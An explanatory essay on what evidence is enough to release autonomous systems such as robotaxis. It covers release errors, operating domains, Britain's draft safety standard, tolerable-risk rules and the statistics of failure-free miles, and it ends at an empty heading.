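# How much evidence of safety is enough before autonomous systems enter public life

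## The release decision and the kinds of evidence for it

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that acts in the world without a person supervising each action. Driverless taxis are the most familiar example. Others include drones that inspect underground mines, robots that inspect nuclear sites, and AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers. Before any such system enters public life, someone has to decide whether there is enough evidence that it is safe. They must answer yes or no without knowing how often the system will fail, because nobody has yet seen it operate at full scale and the tests needed to find out may take too long or put people in danger.

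In Great Britain this decision belongs to the Secretary of State for Transport. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", which requires that its makers intend it to travel autonomously and that it can do so safely and legally, as the Department for Transport explains in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. Companies make similar decisions internally, and far more often. Waymo (2020), the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calls them readiness determinations. Each one covers a specific combination of driving software version, vehicle, use and setting. Waymo requires a new one for a software upgrade, a major hardware change, the removal of the trained operator from the driver's seat or a large expansion of the area served.

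### The two errors

A decision-maker can go wrong by releasing a system that is not safe enough or by withholding one that is. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), a paper on release rules for AI models, defines a probability for each error. The miss rate is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that an acceptable candidate fails it. Acceptability is a property of the candidate, and the tests detect it imperfectly. A stricter pass mark lets fewer unsafe systems through but turns away more safe ones, so reducing both errors at once takes better evidence.

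The two errors harm different people. When an unsafe robotaxi enters service, the victims are its passengers and the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers around it, most of whom never agreed to take part. Investigators can name them and often trace the crash to a fault in the vehicle. When a regulator holds back a robotaxi that would have driven more safely than people do, the victims are the people human drivers go on to hit. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, and nobody could say which of them a driverless car would have saved. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), an article on work by the policy researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, argues for counting these deaths too.

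Delaying a release harms safety only if the system is safer than what it would replace, and the harm grows with the number of trips that would have switched to it. Holding back fifty cars for six months does little direct harm. Kalra and Groves add an indirect harm: driverless cars improve through driving, so a late start postpones later improvements. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry, in which case an early release would keep safer cars off the road too.

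The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how sure a decision-maker needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. His examples were a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for robotaxis. If releasing an unsafe one would do 99 times as much harm as withholding a safe one, the expected harms balance when the chance that the car is unsafe is 1 in 100, so the decision-maker should release it only if the chance is lower than that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of reasoning to tests in which people try to make an AI model misbehave, and ties the strength of evidence required to the relative seriousness of the two errors.

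No test can measure the figure of 99, and some philosophers have objected to letting such judgements into science at all. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, defend that position and review earlier replies to Rudner. Richard Jeffrey denied that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, and Isaac Levi separated accepting a claim as true from acting on it. Neither reply removes the threshold from a release decision, because releasing a system is an act. Levi's distinction does suggest that engineers could report the estimated failure rate and its uncertainty, while a public authority decides what rate to tolerate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, argues for a similar arrangement. In practice the two roles are hard to separate, because engineers still choose which events count as failures and which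 test miles to leave out, and those choices change the estimate that the authority receives.

### Describing the risk of a robotaxi service

A company might want to run driverless taxis in one district of a city, on streets with a 25 mph limit, in daylight and dry weather. These conditions make up the system's operating domain, which engineers call the operational design domain (ODD). It consists of the stated places, roads, speeds, weather and tasks for which the company built the system. The draft global regulation on driverless vehicles requires manufacturers to describe this domain, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley. Software can enforce part of the domain. For example, Waymo's cars reject any route that leaves the approved area. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of robotics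 and verification researchers, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues observe that many deployed systems are reliable only within such limits, which they regard as a legitimate engineering choice in many cases.

The operating domain is the set of situations the car may meet, and the deployment distribution is how often it meets each of them. Two services can share a domain but have very different distributions, for instance if one mostly takes commuters to a station and the other mostly picks people up from crowded bars in the late afternoon.

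Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, here miles driven. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, so three injury crashes in 1.5 million miles make a rate of two per million miles. The rate depends on the deployment distribution as well as the car. If the car has one injury crash per million miles on quiet streets and ten per million on crowded ones, a service that drives 90% of its miles on quiet streets will have 1.9 per million overall. With an even split, it will have 5.5.

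Severity is how much harm a failure does. Farrell and colleagues define risk as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability, a convenient way to rank hazards. Combining the two into one number can mislead, though, because frequent minor damage, such as scraped mirrors, can get the same score as a rare death. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers separately at different levels of severity and gives the most weight to the worst outcomes.

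Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place, including backup brakes, remote assistance and limits on where the car may go. Some always remains, and the British consultation calls it unrealistic to expect that automated vehicles will have no collisions. Waymo's stated aim is therefore the absence of *unreasonable* risk, a phrase from automotive engineering standards. A low crash rate can still mean many injuries in a large fleet. Two hundred cars that each drive 150 miles a day cover about 11 million miles a year. At one injury crash per million miles, the company should expect about 11 such crashes a year, or about 110 with ten times as many cars.

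### Three kinds of evidence

Statistical evidence comes from counting failures over a known exposure. The company drives its robotaxi for a million miles, counts the crashes and works out which failure rates are compatible with the count. This can support a claim like "fewer than two injury crashes per million miles in this district", on the assumption that the future will resemble the sample. Kaur sets three conditions for this kind of inference: the sample must be large enough to tell a real difference from noise, the test cases must represent the deployment distribution, and a good result must reflect a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the test. A million miles driven on quiet mornings would not meet the second condition, even without a crash. Software updates raise a related doubt, because the old version drove those miles. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case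 Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that even with representative tests, past results cannot guarantee future behaviour.

Scenario-based evidence comes from testing the system in chosen situations with stated pass criteria. In a typical test, a dummy pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car passes if it stops in time. Engineers run some of these tests on closed tracks and far more in simulation, where they can include events too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. Waymo drew on crash databases and recordings of ordinary human driving for its collision-avoidance scenarios. Passing is evidence that the car can handle the tested situations. To conclude that the car is safe in traffic, the decision-maker must also assume that the set of scenarios is complete enough, and Waymo accepts that nobody can test every conceivable scenario. Engineers also choose many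 scenarios for their difficulty rather than in proportion to how often they occur, so passing 990 out of 1,000 does not imply a 1% failure rate on the road.

Proof-based evidence, also known as formal verification, is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a precisely written requirement. Farrell and colleagues describe a common form of requirement, in which the system guarantees some properties if others hold. For a robotaxi, the assumptions might be that the car ahead never brakes harder than a stated limit, and that the robotaxi's own brakes act within a stated time and with at least a stated force. The guarantee would be that a robotaxi keeping a calculated gap never hits the car ahead. Unlike testing, a proof covers every case that satisfies the assumptions, including cases nobody has driven or imagined. But it applies to the real car only if the model matches the world,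 and it may not match if, for example, wet leaves weaken the brakes or the sensors fail to detect the car ahead. People also have to agree on the numbers, such as how hard other drivers can brake, and Waymo pointed out that agreement gets harder as traffic gets more complex.

### Distribution shift

All three assumptions can fail together if deployment conditions move away from test conditions, which statisticians call distribution shift. For example, the company might send the robotaxi onto freeways after it has built up a long, clean record on 25 mph streets.

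At 65 mph the car travels 2.6 times as fast as at 25 mph. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so the car needs almost seven times as much road to stop, and its sensors must detect obstacles from much further away. For this reason, Waymo sets a longer forward sensing range for highway speeds. The energy of the moving car rises by the same factor as its braking distance, so an error that would dent a bumper in the city may kill someone on the freeway. The car also meets hardly any pedestrians or cyclists there, but it has to deal with merging lorries, debris and roadworks at speed.

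The miles driven on city streets are no longer a sample of the driving the car will do on freeways. The scenario list includes many parked vans but perhaps no merges. The braking proof is still mathematically correct, but it may assume speeds that the car now exceeds, and Farrell and colleagues warn that operating outside known assumptions can invalidate earlier verification. The car might still do well on freeways, which have no crossings or oncoming traffic, but the company cannot tell from the evidence it has. It would need to gather more before making a separate decision. California's regulator also treated the two settings separately in November 2026. After incursions into construction zones, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but not from city streets (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

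A robotaxi company knows when its cars enter a freeway, but it is harder to tell when a system with many uses has moved into a new setting. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that the more general an AI system is, the more likely it is to encounter cases unlike those in its training or testing.

### The order of the questions

The decision-maker first defines the operating domain, because a failure rate has no clear meaning without one, and then sets a standard for which failures count, how severe they are and what rate of each is tolerable. The next step is to examine the system's recorded miles against that standard and compare them with human driving on the same roads. Some failures will be too rare to appear in those miles. For these the decision-maker turns to simulation, chosen scenarios and proofs, and has to check whether the assumption behind each is believable for this domain.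 Someone must then weigh all the evidence, usually with the help of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for its stated use. If the system is judged safe enough, the decision-maker still has to choose how many cars to release at first and what would lead the company or the regulator to withdraw them.

Regulation follows a similar course. In Great Britain, type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, authorisation determines whether it can drive itself safely and legally, and a regulator then monitors it in use. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems in June 2026. According to Sidley, the draft rules required manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles after release and to report safety-relevant events to the authorities.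 Monitoring provides information that the original decision lacks. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out that a release decision does not record how close the system came to failing the criteria, and that even a wide margin at release does not show how long the system will keep meeting them.

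## Setting the safety standard

Companies usually promise that their driverless cars will be safer than human drivers. Nobody can test that promise until someone decides which human drivers to compare them with, how much safer the cars must be, which harms to count and whether every group of road users has to benefit.

### Safer than whom

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. They asked the public whether the vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. *Automated vehicles* reports that everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. The commissions left the choice to the Secretary of State.

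The average driver's crash rate is all crashes divided by all miles, so it includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose such people drive 5% of the miles and have 21 injury crashes per million miles, while everyone else has one. The average is then two. A robotaxi with 1.5 injury crashes per million miles is 25% below that average, but a sober and attentive driver who switches to it faces an injury crash rate 50% higher than before. The average is still the easiest benchmark to measure, and it is the right one for predicting total injuries if robotaxis replace a typical mix of trips.

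A benchmark based on fault counts only the crashes the car causes. A car could meet it while doing little to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. It could also brake hard for a plastic bag and be hit from behind, and the following driver would usually get the blame. Most drivers cause no crash in a given year, so the benchmark also needs a stated period to separate good drivers from ordinary ones.

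The "careful and competent driver" standard comes from British criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives carelessly if their driving falls below what is expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerously if it falls far below. Courts apply this test to one person's conduct on one occasion. The standard is stricter than average driving, because ordinary drivers have lapses, but nobody has established what crash rate it corresponds to. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more concrete version for automated lane-keeping systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

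### Britain's draft standard

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The draft published in June 2026 sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, which is the lowest level the Act allows.

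The House of Commons Transport Committee called for a more demanding threshold in *Self-driving vehicles* (2023), but the government of the day refused, as Highways News reported in *Government rejects claims driverless safety rules are "too weak and too vague"*. Some respondents to a 2025 call for evidence said that the standard was not high even for humans, and was unambitious for machines with better sensors and faster reactions. They also feared that it would weaken public acceptance.

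The government replied that a higher bar would delay deployment and its expected safety benefits. It would also go beyond the UN's new regulation on automated driving, No. 185, which uses the competent and careful driver as its general standard. One respondent added that very cautious automated cars might provoke people around them into driving more aggressively. The government also objected that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that many of the behaviours people suggested for one were the same as those they listed for careful and competent driving. But according to the consultation, no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either, which weakens this objection. Requiring automated vehicles to beat a measured crash rate by a set percentage would define a higher standard well enough, but the government had also rejected numerical targets.

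Its reasons for doing so were mostly practical. British trials will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results. Crash rates vary between types of road, local data are thin, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Crash statistics also arrive after the vehicles are on the road, too late for the decision to authorise them. The draft therefore describes how a vehicle should behave, which an assessor can examine beforehand in simulation, on a track and on the road. Its ten principles include:

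- obeying traffic laws and the Highway Code;
- predicting hazards and responding to them early;
- adapting to road and weather conditions;
- behaving predictably and interacting safely with other road users and the emergency services;
- driving autonomously only within the limits of the vehicle's design.

The government believes that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers will, as a fleet, be as safe as those drivers. This is the least secure step in its argument. A driving examiner can judge a person in forty minutes because people who handle roundabouts well can usually also recognise a horse, a flood or a child about to run into the road. Software may drive smoothly through the whole test and still be unable to recognise one of these hazards. As a later check, the Act requires the Secretary of State to report each year on how safely the authorised fleet is driving.

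Under the tenth principle, a company that supports its case by comparing its vehicles with human drivers must use data that come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Ordinary crash statistics mix those drivers with everyone else. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee was unconvinced that safety claims based on American cities would hold on London's complex road network.

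#### The public workshops

Before drafting the principles, the government commissioned six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 84 people took part. The share of those surveyed who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards.

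The sample was small and did not represent the country, and the rise partly reflects explanations from the facilitators, who showed participants a graph that placed careful and competent driving well above the average. Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. Without that help, they disagreed widely. Some in the non-drivers' session in Stirling wanted the standard to match or beat the top 5% of drivers, while one participant thought half of all drivers already met it. The researchers recommended criteria that would make the benchmark equal to the very best drivers. The draft statement sets no such criteria, so participants may have approved of something stricter than the government proposes.

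Participants supported using behaviour to judge safety. They talked about anticipation, awareness and consideration for others, and rarely about casualty rates. When asked which evidence they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world crash and injury data. The researchers concluded that regulators may need to assess both behaviour and outcomes.

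#### After the consultation

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the law firm CMS expects the authorisation scheme to begin in the second half of 2027. The government appears not to have responded yet. MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November, and two days later *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) still described the statement as a draft. The IMI, the trade body for motor technicians, complained that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The industry association ITS UK supported the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

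### General rules for tolerable risk

Car safety standards do not specify how much risk is reasonable. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Management Core* that this caused little trouble while someone in the driver's seat could overrule an assistance system, because the abilities of human drivers served as a rough measure of acceptable risk. A car with no driver has no such fallback, and EU rules require its manufacturer to define the acceptance criteria. Regulators in other fields have developed several general rules for answering the same question.

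**Positive risk balance** requires a new system to cause less harm overall than the one it replaces. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this rule in 2017, and the second aim of the British Act is similar. The rule is simple and allows useful technology to be introduced early, but it requires very little more of a company whose cars are already slightly safer than human drivers.

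Under the **as low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) standard, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. If a £200 sensor in each of 1,000 cars would be expected to save one life, the company would have to fit it, even if its cars already crashed less often than human drivers.

The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set outer limits for this rule in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the ALARP rule determines whether a risk is acceptable. About 1,600 people died on British roads in 2024, in a population of some 67 million,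 so the average yearly risk was about 1 in 42,000. That falls between the Executive's limits for the public, although they were not written for road traffic.

A limit on yearly risk per person can be far too lenient for a small fleet. Suppose fifty robotaxis drive 2.5 million miles a year in London and kill one person every ten million miles, several times the human rate. The yearly risk averages about 1 in 36 million across the city's nine million residents, which looks negligible. A regulator would have to apply the limit to the people most exposed and also check the death rate per mile.

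#### The aviation target

Aviation regulators set a numerical target for catastrophic failure conditions, which are those that would prevent an airliner from continuing to fly and land safely. Each should have an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions and divided this rate of system-failure accidents equally among them.

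American roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At 30 mph, a vehicle takes an hour to cover 30 miles, so the hourly rate is

1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 × 30 = 0.00000036,

or one death in about 2.8 million hours. This is 360 times the aviation figure, but the two numbers measure different things. The road figure counts every death from every cause, including drunk driving. The aviation figure is the allowance for a single failure condition, and one such failure could kill everyone on board. Adding up the allowances for all hundred conditions gives one catastrophic failure per ten million hours, and the ratio drops from 360 to 3.6.

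The units also suit different purposes. Aircraft equipment can fail at any time while operating, so engineers find an hourly rate convenient. People use cars to cover a distance, so they can use a rate per mile to compare two ways of making the same trip. Converting between the two rates requires a speed, because the same death rate per mile is twice as high per hour at 60 mph as at 30 mph.

The EU's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but lets manufacturers justify a different measure.

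### What risk the public accepts

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer acceptable risk from how people already behaved. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of various activities with their economic benefits. He estimated that people accept risks about a thousand times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them.

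People may tolerate a danger because they do not know about it or cannot escape it, so their behaviour does not reliably show consent. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Fischhoff and colleagues (1978) instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and their spouses to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The respondents generally considered current risks too high, so the risks that society had historically tolerated did not match the ones they called acceptable.

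Liu and colleagues (2019) applied this direct approach to self-driving cars in a survey of 499 people in China. Each person judged whether a given frequency of traffic deaths was acceptable for either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerated equally. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the existing one.

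*Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by DG Cities, a consultancy that also worked on the government's workshops, describes a similar preference in Britain. Only 3.7% of respondents would use an automated vehicle slightly less safe than a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 36.8% for one equally safe, 56.5% for one slightly safer and about three-quarters for one much safer. Most respondents would therefore not use a vehicle that was only as safe as the draft British standard requires.

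Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) offer part of the explanation. In three studies with more than 4,500 participants, they found that people tend to distrust algorithms and to think they drive better than average. Someone who believes they are an excellent driver sees no benefit in a car that is only better than the average driver.

These results should inform a safety standard but not determine it. A car that is only as safe as a good human driver may still reduce deaths among those who ride in it, even if some people refuse to. The surveys also rely on hypothetical safety levels that no passenger can observe, and people may change their minds after a few uneventful trips. Passengers' willingness to ride does not settle whether pedestrians should have to share the street with the car.

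### Which harms count

A standard based only on deaths would cover the gravest harm, but deaths are too rare to judge a small fleet by. Injuries and vehicle damage provide information sooner, although a car could have fewer minor crashes than human drivers and still be worse in the most serious ones. Salem and colleagues note that automotive standards focus on physical injury, while some stakeholders also count property damage.

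Other harms may never appear in a crash record. *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*, an article in Streetsblog USA, which campaigns for safer streets and public transport, lists robotaxis that parked in bike lanes, passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles. Someone could die because a stopped car delayed an ambulance, even if there was no collision. The draft British principles address some of these harms by requiring safe interaction with emergency services, but they leave passenger wellbeing and cyber resilience to other parts of the regulatory system.

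### Who bears the risk

An overall improvement in safety can hide an added danger to one group. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis replacing them would injure 400 occupants and 250 pedestrians. Total injuries would fall by 35%, but pedestrian injuries would rise by 25%. Many of those pedestrians would not benefit from the service.

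Laboratory evidence gives some reason to worry about children. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li et al., 2024) tested eight pedestrian-detection programs on street images and found that the proportion of children they missed was about 20% higher than the proportion of adults. These research programs used only images, so a robotaxi that also uses radar and laser sensors may do better. The government cites Waymo figures that show fewer injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but these figures do not separate children from adults.

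One reply is that the city should decide based on total injuries, since blocking the robotaxis in this example would leave 350 more people injured each year. That argument is strong if the city must accept the service as it is, but the company can usually change it first, for example by lowering speeds near schools or keeping the cars off crowded streets. The draft British principles take a middle position, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This allows some increase, but the draft does not specify how much.

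A stricter rule would name a few groups in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children, and require that none of them face more risk than they do from human drivers. Regulators could not extend it to every possible group, because with enough groups, some would look worse off by chance. Even a short list makes the evidence harder to collect. If children suffer one in twenty of the injuries, the company needs about twenty times as many miles to record a given number of injuries to children as to record that number across the whole population.

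## Calculating what failure-free miles show

Suppose a company's robotaxis have driven ten million miles without killing anyone. That is too few miles to show that they are safer than human drivers. American roads had about one death per 92 million vehicle miles in 2013. Robotaxis that killed someone every 50 million miles on average, nearly twice the national rate, would still have an 82% chance of driving ten million miles without a death. A clean record rules out only failure rates high enough that a failure would probably have happened by then.

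### The rule of three

The usual calculation assumes that failures follow a Poisson process, meaning that they occur at a constant average rate and independently of one another. If the rate is r failures per mile, the chance of driving one mile without a failure is about 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is about (1 − r)^n. When r is small, this is almost exactly exp(−rn), where exp is the exponential function and rn is the expected number of failures.

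The decision-maker then chooses how unlikely a clean record must be before they reject a failure rate. With the common choice of 5%, the highest rate they cannot reject is the one for which

exp(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

r ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After ten million miles without a death, the bound is 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the American rate. To bring the bound down to that rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the company would need

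n = 2.996 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death.

The company could then claim, with 95% confidence, that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. This means that if the cars were deadlier, they would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. A 99% confidence level would require 422 million miles, and a 50% level only 64 million.

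A regulator that required 275 million miles without a death would usually reject a robotaxi twice as safe as human drivers, because it would have only a 22% chance of meeting that requirement. A robotaxi ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to answer three questions about their safety. The first is the question above. The second is how many miles it takes to estimate their failure rate to within 20%, and the third is how many it takes to show that they are safer than human drivers if they are in fact 20% safer. All three answers use 95% confidence.

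| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Safer than human drivers, if truly 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second answer is larger because a precise estimate requires many failures. A count of x failures typically varies by about the square root of x, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that amount on either side. For the interval to extend only 20% either side of the estimate, 1.96/√x must equal 0.2, so x must be about 96. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would occur in 8.8 billion miles.

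For the third question, the cars have 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the test has to distinguish this from 1.09. The formula is

n = s × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − s))²,

where s is the safer rate and h the human rate, both per mile. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%. The 0.842 gives cars that really are 20% safer an 80% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test. The result is 11.3 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion for the same comparison. It leaves out the 0.842, so the safer cars would have only an even chance of passing.

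Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two rates, small improvements are extremely hard to show. Showing that cars are 5% safer would take 215 billion miles. People would also die while the evidence was being gathered. Over 11.3 billion miles, the fleet that is 20% safer would kill about 99 people, compared with 124 for human drivers. If a regulator only wanted assurance that the cars were no more than 20% worse than human drivers, cars that were actually 20% better would need about 2.8 billion miles.

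Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, which would cover 22 million miles a year. That fleet would need 12.5 years to answer the first question for deaths, 400 years for the second and 500 for the third. Commercial fleets can drive much further. Two thousand cars that each drive 150 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in two and a half years, and Waymo has already driven many millions of miles. But a company can hardly run a fleet that size without first releasing it, so these miles come too late to inform the decision to release the cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show before release that a car is safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

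Kalra and Paddock published a journal version later that year with the same figures. They add that developers will probably improve their cars during a test of several years, so the early miles would be evidence about a different vehicle. They also disclose that Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project, though anyone can check the arithmetic. In both versions, they treat the death rate for human drivers as exactly known, but it is an estimate, and it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Allowing for this uncertainty would raise the required mileage further.

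Fewer miles are needed if testers count something more common than deaths. The safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list, suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will still stop many of them from becoming fatal. He estimated that this would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. His suggestion works only if driverless cars' crashes are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers'.

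### When a failure occurs

A single death raises the upper bound on the failure rate, but the record is still useful. The chance of at most one failure in n miles is exp(−rn) × (1 + rn). This equals 5% when rn = 4.74, so the bound rises from 3/n to 4.74/n. With two failures it is 6.30/n. A company with 300 million miles and no deaths can claim a rate of at most 1.0 deaths per 100 million miles. One death would raise that bound to 1.6, and two would raise it to 2.1. To claim parity with human drivers, the company would need 435 million miles with one death or 578 million with two.

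If a death occurred during a planned 275-million-mile test, a company might be tempted to blame bad luck and continue to 435 million miles. After a second death, it could continue to 578 million. Each target is correct for a test planned at that length, but trying them in turn gives the company three chances to pass. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the length of the test in advance or by setting stricter targets that allow for the extra attempts.

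### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation's target for a single catastrophic failure condition, about one occurrence in a billion flight hours, is much harder to demonstrate. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it would take 3 billion failure-free hours of testing. That is about 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand units.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether better methods could close this gap for software. They first considered extrapolating a program's reliability from the bugs engineers had already fixed. In one experiment, the chance that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one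 failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take hundreds of thousands of years.

The other method they considered was redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more simultaneous failures than they would have if the failures were independent. Testing also can't establish independence at very low failure rates, because two versions that fail together once in ten million hours on average would most likely run for a century without doing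 so. A robotaxi with a backup driving program would raise the same doubt about independence if both programs had learned from similar data.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion for someone with no previous knowledge of a system. After watching it run for t hours without a failure, that person should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without one. To give it an even chance of running for a billion failure-free hours, they would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure.

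A developer's good record with earlier products is useful but limited evidence that the next one will be safe. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12. When Littlewood and Strigini were writing, aviation guidance set no numerical failure rate for software and relied on good development practice instead. They thought this gave far less assurance than was needed.

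Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at this work in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and judged that its basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but assessors then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that checked the results. They also wrote that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it, and denied having set a fixed one.

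### Adding prior confidence

Assessors rarely start with no knowledge of a system. Before a robotaxi goes on the road, engineers have run it in simulation and may have verified some of its simpler parts, such as a system that stops the car if the main software fails. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with the results of road tests. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, then shifts probability towards the rates that best predict the test results.

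However, nobody can justify a separate probability for every possible failure rate. When there are few failures or none, the answer can depend heavily on details the assessor chose for mathematical convenience. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London, avoids this by having the assessor state only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car has met its design goal. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the safety claim.

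*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to driverless cars. In its example, the design goal is a death rate one-hundredth that of human drivers, and the company wants to claim only that its cars are no deadlier than human drivers. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet the goal.

If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior puts all of the 90% on cars that only just meet the goal, because a clean record supports them less than it would support even safer cars. It puts the other 10% on cars that are barely deadlier than human drivers, because a clean record counts against them less than it would against worse ones. The confidence that the claim is true after n miles is then

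0.9 × exp(−gn) ÷ (0.9 × exp(−gn) + 0.1 × exp(−hn)),

where g is the goal and h the human rate. After 69 million miles without a death, exp(−gn) is 0.99 and exp(−hn) is 0.47, which makes the confidence 95%. The rule of three would require 275 million miles, so the prior saves three-quarters of the testing.

The saving depends on how confident the assessor was at the start. With 50% prior confidence, the company would need 273 million miles, almost the same as under the rule of three, and with 10% it would need 476 million. With 95%, it would need none, because the assessor would already have the required confidence. In the original example, the road test only raises confidence from 90% to 95%, and the design evidence has to justify the initial 90%.

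#### If the prior is wrong

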